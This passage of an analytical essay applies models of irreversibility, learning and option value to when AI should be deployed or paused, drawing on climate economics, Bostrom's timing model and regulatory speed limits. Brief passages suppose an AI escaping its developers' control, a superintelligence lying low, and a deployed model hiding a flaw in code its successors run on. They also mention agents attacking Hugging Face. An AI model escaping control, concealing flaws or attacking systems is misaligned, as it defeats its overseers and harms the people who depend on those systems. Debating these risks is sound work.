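Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions. His theorem therefore cannot settle whether the prospect of learning favours lower emissions. Ulph and Ulph found another condition under which it does, but in some cases their model favours higher emissions. Times Higher Education reported the work as finding that cutting emissions would be economically damaging and that increasing them might even be beneficial. That goes well beyond the theory, which compares the best policy for people who expect to learn with the best policy for those who do not. Both policies could involve emitting far less than the world does today.

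Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when learning favours precaution in a problem of this kind. In their model people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much of it has built up. Better information will help them choose their later consumption, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But their later exposure to the risk will also vary more with the news, and people who want to protect themselves against an uncertain future will consume less now. Economists call the strength of that motive prudence. If v is the utility of later consumption, absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Better information reduces early consumption only if

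P > 2A.

If relative risk aversion is constant, this condition requires the coefficient to be below 1, as in Epstein's savings problem. Estimates of the coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail. For many other utility functions there is no general answer, unless the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes.

The analysis so far leaves out irreversibility. Gollier and colleagues add it by assuming that people cannot remove what they have already released. In their simulations with a risk-aversion parameter of 0.5, early consumption falls from 10 with no learning to 4 with the most informative evidence they tried, or to less than 2 if releases are irreversible. When the parameter is 2, the effect of learning alone and the effect of irreversibility oppose each other, so slightly better information can reduce early consumption at one level of learning and increase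 it at another. With logarithmic utility, where the parameter is 1, learning matters only if releases are irreversible. Many climate models assumed logarithmic utility, which Gollier and colleagues suggest may be why learning hardly mattered in their results.

Later work is more favourable to the irreversibility effect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, and that it will hold if information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. It fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* reaches a similar conclusion using a more general definition.

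For AI, the climate results matter most for gradual decisions, such as how quickly to expand the use of systems whose harms build up with use. In those decisions, expecting to know more later is not enough to justify holding back. The results matter less for a launch that could destroy everything in one step, because that decision is close to all or nothing.

### When waiting is irreversible too

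Precaution has irreversible costs of its own. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two irreversibilities that "work in opposite directions". Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act before knowing how harmful it is. But a policy against pollution may force firms to replace their machines, and there is a reason to wait because nobody can recover that expense if the pollution proves harmless.

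In Pindyck's models, greater uncertainty always means adopting the policy later. In one numerical example, where pollution never decays, the government should act once the stock of pollution passes 6.7 million tons. If random fluctuations in the stock are four times as large, it should wait until the stock passes 16.2 million tons. This is because adopting the policy commits society to the costs of lower emissions indefinitely, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. Pindyck acknowledges that it may be extreme to assume that none of the policy's costs can be recovered.

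If we apply this reasoning to AI, launching commits society to a whole future, while a month's delay forgoes only that month's benefits, so uncertainty should favour a later launch. But a ban intended to last for generations looks more like Pindyck's pollution policy. Many of the people who lose out under it would die before it was lifted, and lifting it early would not help those who had already died.

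If someone dies during a delay from a disease that AI would have cured, that loss is as irreversible as any a launch might cause, but the two enter the calculation differently. In the launch example, the loss from waiting is already unrecoverable, because the decision-maker incurs it whatever she learns. The finality of those deaths is a good reason to set that loss high, perhaps at 45 instead of 10, but counting their finality again as lost option value would be a mistake. The finality of a launch also leaves her unable to act on what she learns afterwards, whereas after one period of delay she can still launch or wait again.

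### Barnett's objection

Economists' arguments about pollution have a less mathematical counterpart in the debate about AI. In February 2024, Matthew Barnett discussed the option value argument in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a page of short posts he started that year on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter, emre kaplan, had argued for delay because he expected AI to change the world irreversibly and thought we could still learn about it before training the most powerful systems. He thought a 2 per cent better chance of reaching "utopia" instead of "mediocrity" mattered far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner.

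Barnett replied that all actions are irreversible in a sense. He granted that large changes tend to be harder to undo than small ones, but the argument for delay then seemed to him to amount to a rule that we should generally delay large changes. Such a rule would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, answered that delaying industrialisation might have been right if people at the time could have used the information they gained by waiting, but they could not have. Caution could still have been the right attitude beforehand, even though it is easy to see now that the industrial revolution went well overall.

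Michael_PJ's answer is a good one. If a decade without steam engines would have taught people little about industrial society, the value of information was close to zero and the option value argument gave no reason to delay. But by the same reasoning, those who would delay AI have to show that a decade without more powerful systems would teach us more than that.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that caution across a whole society is "not a costless or neutral stance". It usually requires regulation from above, which restricts people's freedom to innovate, and it postpones medical advances that could save lives. He can think of no historical case where a general principle of caution before momentous changes was clearly vindicated, and his default is a presumption of liberty.

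Barnett's historical argument is weaker than it looks. Gollier and colleagues cite asbestos, and blood products that transmitted AIDS, as dangers that experts were once unsure about. Earlier caution would have saved lives in both cases. These cases were much smaller than the ones Barnett has in mind, but we could not have a precedent for a technology that kills everyone, because nobody would survive to cite it. Barnett is right, though, that delay is not neutral, because it means choosing one set of risks and losses over another. Calling this "preserving option value" does not make the losses smaller.

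Barnett does not oppose every delay either. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for a cut of one point. The first trade cuts the risk by ten points per year of delay and the second by a tenth of a point, so his examples do not settle where in that hundredfold range a delay becomes acceptable. Kaplan's trade of ten years for 2 per cent falls near the bottom of the range, although it concerns a good future rather than extinction. Barnett favours acceleration because he believes that the risk of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Someone who shares his view of option value could still want a pause if she thought that a year of work would make a launch much safer.

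### The option value of not regulating yet

If an uncertain legislator can lose by acting too soon, the case for waiting also applies to AI laws. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's paper on regulation made this point in general terms, and Will Rinehart (2025) applies it to AI in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In response to the common worry that technology is moving faster than the law, he argues that it is often best to let the gap widen when a technology is new, because lawmakers can then see where problems actually arise. A regulator who waits can still act later, and Rinehart counts that flexibility as part of the value of not regulating.

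Rinehart answers critics who say the risks are too great to wait by arguing that governments already have the means to respond. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He thinks rushed state laws are a poor way to deal with speculative risks, which should be handled at the federal level. For existential risks, he considers detection more important than prevention.

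The argument for regulating only after harms appear is reasonable when the harms show up in ordinary use and courts or regulators can correct them. If a hiring program discriminates, its victims can sue and the firm can replace it, while a detailed statute about today's software may soon be out of date. The argument is much weaker for the launch of a system that nobody can recall, because detecting a danger helps only if somebody can still stop it. A legislature can't prevent a launch that has already happened, but it can lift a pause it has imposed, at least in principle.

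In practice, a pause may get stuck, so that no launch ever follows even if the test clears the system. The launch example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the delay cost is again 10 and the chance of getting stuck is r. With a perfect test, the pause is worth (1 − r) × 80 − 10, which beats launching now as long as r is less than three in eight. With the weak test, which misses half of the catastrophic systems, the pause is worth (1 − r) × 60 − 10, and r has to be less than one in six. A legislature should therefore accept a greater risk of getting stuck when a pause will bring better information.

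How easily a law can be undone depends partly on how legislators write it. A law that expires unless they renew it is easier to undo than one they must vote to repeal. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may similarly be better than a permanent one if it leaves more flexibility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that governments would presumably find harder to abandon than a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

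It also matters whether legislators learn faster by leaving AI alone or by restraining it. Rinehart's approach relies on problems becoming visible as people use the technology. This works well if today's systems fail in recoverable ways that give early warning of what more powerful ones would do. If the worst failures appear only in systems that can no longer be withdrawn, legislators will not see them in time, and would do better to restrain developers while research continues. But if researchers can learn little without building more powerful systems, legislators will know little more at the end of a pause than they did at the start.

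## Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Legislators would learn from a pause only if information or safety knowledge grows while developers hold the technology back. This happens in learning by waiting, where the knowledge comes with time and research. In learning by doing, it comes only as developers take the technology further or more people use it.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, so much else depends on the technology that control has become "costly and slow". One of his examples is an early twentieth-century royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. The commissioners could not have foreseen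 the car's larger effects confidently enough to restrict it.

Both sides of the argument over delaying AI can use Collingridge's dilemma. If harms are hard to correct later, there is reason to hold back now, but if they are hard to foresee, holding back may teach us little. Collingridge put little faith in forecasting and advised people to prefer technologies that they could still change after wide adoption, so that mistakes would be easy to find and fix. This is good advice for a hiring program, but nobody can follow it with a launch that cannot be recalled.

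### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's approach, iterative deployment, is to release gradually more capable systems and learn from each. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". In its experience, what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, so it wanted to release weaker versions first to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". A gradual transition would also give the public and governments time to see what the systems do and to adapt. OpenAI added that it would change its deployment plans significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

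In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it had once imagined AGI arriving at a single moment, and had treated early models with great caution as practice for that moment. It now expected a continuous series of improving systems, in which experience with each system is the best preparation for the next.

Learning by doing directly answers MIRI's worry about a first critical try, because it replaces one large test with many small ones. Engineers have made most technologies safe this way. Millions of users will find faults and misuses that no laboratory would have thought to test for.

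MIRI's objection, that experience with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, could hold even if capabilities improve smoothly. One system might be just too weak to escape its developers' control, and the next, only slightly more capable, just strong enough. A company that had learned everything about the weaker system could still lose control of the stronger one. Iterative deployment therefore works only if failures, as well as capabilities, grow gradually. Each release also makes more customers depend on the technology, and OpenAI's argument does not remove this part of Collingridge's dilemma.

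### When knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology makes output grow faster, but with probability μ it will lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at an unpredictable time, with a constant yearly rate λ. It does damage in every sector that uses the new technology, and each of those sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

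Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. They revise their estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The equation means that the odds of a disaster, μ/(1 − μ), shrink at the rate λ. If people start by putting the probability of a disaster at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, their estimate falls to 8.4 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3.3 per cent after 40.

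A sector should switch when the output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. The sectors with the least to lose should switch first. The most damage a sector should risk depends on 1/μ, so when μ is already small, each further fall in μ makes the switch worthwhile for many more sectors. Adoption therefore starts slowly and then accelerates.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and people discount the future at 4 per cent. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. If a disaster is coming, the average wait for it is 20 years. The initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also covers lesser disasters.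 If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. By their formula, no sector should switch for the first 18 years, half should have switched by about year 35, and the rest should follow within another eight or so.

If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth favours slower adoption here for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows along with the technology, and more of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a few decades' delay removes a smaller share of the total. People who die in those decades still lose out from the delay. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

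These numbers are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain they are. A deeper problem is the model's assumption that a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors have switched. In the slower-growing case, people's confidence that the technology is safe rises from 80 to 91 per cent over 18 years in which nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which a small team can study with a handful of machines, but less so for harms that appear only when millions of people change their habits.

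### When knowledge comes only with use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, which he published in a journal the following year, changes that assumption. He has two periods and a regulator who decides how widely people may adopt AI in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share x of the economy that has adopted it. A regulator who starts with a probability μ of harm and sees no sign of it will revise that probability to

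μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

With no adoption, x is zero and the estimate stays at μ. With full adoption, she learns the truth.

Suppose, for illustration, that full adoption brings benefits of 10 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 30. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A regulator who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below one in three. At 40 per cent, a period of full adoption has an expected value of 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2. But if she can withdraw AI when it proves harmful, she has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the benefits in the second period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4, so she should accept the expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

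If adoption is irreversible, she has to keep whatever she adopts in the first period. The best first-period adoption is then as follows.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn, reversible or not | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | Full | 59% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 40% | None | Full | None |

(These figures maximise the payoffs in Gans's model. The formula printed in his 2024 draft for partial adoption gives higher figures, but it does not follow from those payoffs.)

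The prospect of learning makes the optimist at 30 per cent more cautious, because she can hold some sectors back until she knows more. It makes the pessimist at 35 per cent bolder, because she would learn nothing without some adoption. At 40 per cent, the irreversible losses are too large to justify adopting in order to learn.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence arrives even if nobody adopts the technology. If adoption is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to delay a technology that looks worth using, since people can use it while the research continues and stop if the results are bad. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning may favour slower adoption but never faster. So two people who agree on the size of the danger can disagree about a pause only because they have different views on where evidence comes from.

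Laboratory tests work well when real-world conditions resemble those in the test, as they often do for drugs and building materials. Gans thinks they work badly when the results depend on how people react. A trial may show that students use AI to cheat on assignments, but not whether they learn more from personal tutoring over several years. He also notes that regulators may discover a harm only after the industry has settled on one design, when no good alternative is left. He therefore favours funding several designs early, which would address part of Collingridge's dilemma without anyone having to foresee the harm.

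His model probably exaggerates how much adoption is needed. A trial with a few thousand patients can reveal a lot about a drug that millions will take, because its value depends on the number of patients and how well they represent the rest, not on their share of the population. Some harms appear only at scale, but a well-run pilot would reveal many others. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary by Gans, recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. That advice is easier to accept than general acceleration. His main concern is harms such as job losses and misinformation, which have precedents and which governments can respond to afterwards.

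### Speed limits

Acemoglu and Lensman find that unregulated firms would adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. Firms may also know things about the technology that regulators do not. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what a regulator facing both problems should do when people learn about the technology both by using it and as time passes.

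In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns both by scaling up and by staying at the same level while time passes. It may need to do both to discover some things, such as a side effect that appears only after a large system has run for a while. The regulator never knows more than the firm and may know much less. The firm is more willing to gamble than society, because it suffers less if the technology is harmful or gains disproportionately if it is beneficial.

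An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale the technology by each date. The firm can scale up to the cap without penalty but may not exceed it. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far she would scale the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. As she learns more, she can raise the cap or leave it where it is. A pause is a speed limit that stays at the current level for a time.

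No other tax or rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the firm learns and however much it likes risk (Theorem 1). The regulator cannot guarantee more than she would achieve by running the technology herself, because the firm may know nothing that she does not. The cap ensures that she does at least that well. If the firm goes up to the cap, it does what she would have done. If it stops short, even though it is keener on risk than she is, it must have found a reason for caution, and society benefits from its restraint.

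Many policies would look good when the regulator announced them but bad later, and a firm that expected her to change course could exploit this. Theorem 2 states that, among policies with the same guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one she would never have reason to abandon, provided there are finitely many levels of technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become beneficial in the meantime, for example because safety research succeeds. This possibility gives the regulator another reason to go slowly, especially if harms are harder to repair at a larger scale.

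The theorems establish the form of the rule but not the level of the cap. A regulator who thinks AI is almost certainly safe will set a cap that hardly slows anyone, while one who fears extinction may set it at today's level. Either regulator also needs a way to measure how far a firm has scaled. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should choose the cap and how to enforce it. Writing in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they said that the 2023 call for a pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal.

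### Catastrophes without warning

Starting small helps in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because a disaster harms only the sectors that have already switched. In Gans's model, the regulator likewise gets her evidence while she can still stop the rest of the economy from adopting AI. Trying a system in one sector first would not help if it could kill everyone. Learning by doing is hardest to justify when a harm gives no sign until it is irreversible.

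What a quiet record is worth depends on how likely the quiet would have been if the technology were dangerous. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the current way of building AI will end in catastrophe, and three years pass without a serious incident. If a dangerous technology would cause a visible but survivable accident in half of all years, it would stay quiet for three years only one time in eight. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger is now

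(0.2 × 0.125) / (0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8) = 0.03.

Three years without an accident have cut the estimate from 20 per cent to 3. If a dangerous technology would cause an accident only one year in twenty, there would be an 86 per cent chance of no accident in three years, and the estimate would fall only to 17.7 per cent. If it would give no warning at all, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent however long the wait.

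MIRI's claim that a superintelligence would lie low implies that a dangerous system would very probably have no visible misbehaviour on its record. Misbehaviour by weaker systems counts somewhat against the claim, but it also means that the record is no longer clean.

Even a little reassurance can be dangerous if the decision-maker bears only part of the risk. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied a firm that learns only by developing its technology further. The absence of disaster can produce what they call "weak optimism", making the firm just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. With the payoffs of the launch example, society should launch only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in three. A firm that kept all the benefits and bore a quarter of the harm would launch at anything below two in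 three. If a year without disaster lowered the estimate from 70 per cent to 60, the firm would decide to launch, although the risk would still be too high for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that this process arises naturally when harms are rare and extreme, and that losses can be unbounded without a hard limit on development.

For decades, environmental economists have studied catastrophes that come without warning. In *Endangered aquifers*, Tsur and Zemel (2002) consider a coastal town that pumps fresh water from the ground. If the water falls below some level, the sea may rush in and ruin the supply. If the town knew that level, it would keep the water above it, and the size of the potential damage would not affect its policy. If it does not know the level, the right policy depends on what sets off the disaster.

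If the danger depends only on the water level, every level the town has already reached is safe and only a new low is risky. Over a range of levels, the town should then stay where it is, pumping no more than the rain replaces. Similarly, someone who thinks the danger of AI depends only on capability could keep using today's systems indefinitely and refuse to build stronger ones. If chance events underground can also let the sea in, no water level is perfectly safe.

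Safety at one level of capability may be weak evidence about the next. Suppose four more levels remain, with a 5 per cent chance that each is the one that brings catastrophe and an 80 per cent chance that none of them is. After three safe levels, the total remaining risk has fallen from 20 per cent to 0.05/0.85, or 5.9 per cent. All of that risk is in the fourth level, which is now slightly more dangerous than the first was at 5 per cent. If the chances rise with each level, at 1, 2, 5 and 12 per cent, the fourth carries a risk of 13 per cent after three safe levels.

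These calculations assume that a catastrophe strikes as soon as someone crosses the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2026) drop that assumption in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. They compare the planner to a skater who may turn back after the ice first cracks but before it breaks, except that the planner cannot see the crack. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which it will melt catastrophically, without anyone knowing yet. Something similar could happen with AI if, for example, a deployed model had hidden a flaw in code that its successors would run on.

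Liski and Salanié call the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past". This probability is higher after a rapid recent advance than after the same advance spread over a long period, because there has been less time for any damage to show. It falls if people stop advancing and no catastrophe occurs.

How a planner should respond depends on whether pulling back would reduce the damage. If it would help little, a larger legacy is a reason to be less cautious, since she may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. If it would help a lot, she should pull back, wait for the legacy to shrink, and then advance again, perhaps beyond the point where she stopped. In a pandemic, this could mean a strict early lockdown followed by a period of letting infections rise. For the same reason, a temporary pause on AI could make sense even if researchers discovered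 nothing during it, provided the pause would limit the harm from a catastrophe already under way.

Such a pause would reveal only whether past steps were safe. In the example with a 5 per cent risk at each of four levels, suppose developers have climbed three levels at yearly intervals, reaching the third today. Once triggered, a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of striking in each year that follows. If nothing has happened so far, there is a 9.3 per cent chance that a catastrophe has already been triggered. After a three-year pause without incident, that chance falls to 1.3 per cent. The risk of the fourth step, however, rises slightly over the pause, from 5.3 to 5.8 per cent, and only research into that step could lower its risk before anyone takes it.

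## What delay costs people alive now, and how long they should wait

If research lowers launch risk a little every year, a later launch is safer, but more of the people alive today die before it happens. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people alive today should wait if only their interests count. This person-affecting view leaves out anyone whose existence depends on our choice.

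Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, whereas its opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation she has only months to live, and her daily risk of a fatal attack keeps rising. Whether and when she should have the operation depends on how much she could gain and whether a more skilful surgeon may become available. Bostrom sees humanity in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

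The comparison exaggerates the urgency for most people. Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, not a few months. A closer parallel would be someone in fair health who is considering an experimental operation that will either kill him or keep him young, and who has time to find out how quickly the surgeons are improving before he decides.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy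 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew many objections when Bostrom also posted it on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One commenter wrote that the model made a 97 per cent risk acceptable. Bostrom replied that it shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, under the given assumptions, and that the word "acceptable" could be highly misleading. Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise even when almost everyone is likely to lose years of life. At a risk of 96 per cent, launching would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but it would very probably kill everyone at once.

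### When to launch

In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Launch risk starts at p₀ and falls each year by a fraction g, the safety progress rate. As a continuous rate this is r = −ln(1 − g), so the launch risk after t years is p = p₀e^(−rt). If the launch takes place at time t, the average person can expect to live for

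E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p)/m₁

years. The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

Now suppose she is still alive and considers waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting, launch risk falls by r × p, which is worth rp/m₁ years of life to her, and she also lives through the year itself. But she has a chance m₀ of dying during the year, which would cost her the (1 − p)/m₁ years she could have expected from launching. At the best launch date, the gains equal the loss:

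1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Solving for p gives the launch risk at which waiting should end:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If launch risk is already below p*, people should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*) years for it to fall to p*. If g is 10 per cent, r is 0.105 and p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 per cent. Risk then takes 9.4 years to fall from 50 per cent to p*.

The table applies these formulas to other rates of progress. The waiting times are new calculations, and they match Bostrom's in every case he also published.

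| Safety progress per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

In the 9.4-year case, about 21 of every 100 people alive today would die before the launch, and the other 79 would face a 19 per cent chance of being killed by it. Each person's overall chance of reaching the long life would be about 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with an immediate launch, and life expectancy would rise from 700 to about 910 years. If they waited 20 years, the launch risk would be only 6 per cent, but so many people would have died in the meantime that the overall chance of reaching the long life would fall to 57 per cent.

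The optimal wait is short when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If progress cuts launch risk by 90 per cent a year, the risk falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent in the first year and to 0.5 per cent in the second, so waiting longer can remove little more. If progress cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it from 50 per cent to 49.5 per cent, while 2.5 per cent of the people in the model die. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when progress is between 7 and 8 per cent a year. If progress is below about 2.3 per cent a year, the optimal choice in the model is to launch at once.

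Pessimism about safety research is therefore a reason to hurry in this model, unless the danger is extreme or something else makes waiting less harmful. Amodei hopes the risk can be greatly reduced in a year or two, which implies fast progress. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, safety progress of 50 to 90 per cent a year would justify waiting about that long. MIRI expects safety to take far longer, which in this model would be a reason not to wait. The answer depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, and nobody knows what that rate is or how much it would fall if a pause also stopped learning by doing.

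The risk at which to launch does not depend on the starting risk. Someone who puts the starting risk at 95 per cent, near MIRI's estimate, should wait 15.5 years with 10 per cent progress and then launch at the same 19 per cent. With 1 per cent progress, they should wait about 31 years and launch at 69 per cent. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for this case, which does not fit his formula.) MIRI would presumably reject both launches, so it disagrees with Bostrom about more than how dangerous a launch would be today.

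One commenter worried that people who reran the model every year would postpone the launch every time. That would happen only if safety research made no progress. The rule is to launch once risk falls to a set level, so as long as research brings the actual risk closer to that level, the recommended wait gets shorter with each rerun.

### How many lives a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. A year's delay would lose roughly that many lives if the launch would have succeeded and ended death immediately. In a world of about 8 billion people, each percentage point of launch risk means 80 million expected deaths. By this count, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts launch risk by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. The required cut is a little smaller if the launch might fail, because a failed launch would not have saved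 anyone.

Counting lives this way supports both of Barnett's judgments. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten percentage points, which would save an expected 800 million lives and lose up to 62 million. He would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, which would save an expected 80 million and lose up to 620 million. His examples left open where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable delays lies, and this count puts it nearer to the trade he would refuse.

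Bostrom's timing model assumes a constant death rate, which makes no difference to the 97 per cent result but shortens the recommended delay by several years. The assumed rate of one in 40 a year would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Real death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply in old age, so the average person can have 40 years left even though fewer than one in 100 people die each year. The model's launch rule still holds if m₀ stands for the death rate at the time of launch. If that rate is today's 0.8 per cent and safety progress cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the risk at which to launch falls from 19 per cent to 6 per cent, and the wait, starting from a 50 per cent risk, grows from 9.4 years to about 19. By then the people alive today would be older and dying at a higher rate. If that rate had risen to 1.2 per cent, the wait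 would be about 16 years.

The average also hides how much the answer depends on age. Someone with a 10 per cent yearly chance of dying should wait only about four months from the same starting point. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that a successful launch is supposed to provide, so if only longevity mattered, she should wait for decades, until her own risk begins to climb. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. Society cannot give each person a separate launch date, and the average does not settle the moral question of whether to give priority to those who are worse off.

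### Discounting and a better life

The calculations so far count every year of life equally, however distant. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years simply because they are later, which economists call pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life 23 years ahead counts about half as much as a year now, and one a century ahead counts about 5 per cent as much. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 present years and a 40-year life about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

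If ρ is the discount rate, the risk at which to launch becomes

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

With a starting risk of 50 per cent and 10 per cent progress, discounting at 3 per cent lengthens the recommended wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. At 1 per cent progress, the same discounting changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. At 0.1 per cent, the recommended wait in Bostrom's table is 142 years, which for people alive today amounts to never launching, since none of them would live to benefit.

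Discounting has the opposite effect if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. Impatient people then want the better life to start soon. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. The value of living on without a launch is A = q₀/(m₀ + ρ), the value of a successful launch is C = q₁/(m₁ + ρ), and people should launch when the risk falls to

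p* = (m₀ + ρ)(C − A) / [C(m₀ + ρ + r)].

The waits below again assume a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

Without discounting, a higher quality of life barely affects the wait, because 1,400 years are already worth so much more than 40. With discounting, it shortens the wait a lot, but only up to a point. Even an infinitely good life would leave a wait of 3.6 years, because the better that life would be, the more important it is not to lose it through a careless launch.

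### What a launch would have to deliver

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides, and more radical technologies could extend life much further. Some LessWrong readers thought it was arbitrary and expected a much higher one. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is quite high.

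Others may find the figure wildly optimistic. It holds only if medicine defeats ageing in almost everyone and civilisation then stays safe for more than a thousand years. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a war or disaster that killed everyone, the average would fall to about 580 years. The next table shows how much the figure matters when the risk starts at 50 per cent, progress is 10 per cent and there is no discounting.

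| Average life left after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 19.5 years |
| 80 years | 50% | 15.7 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 9.1 years |

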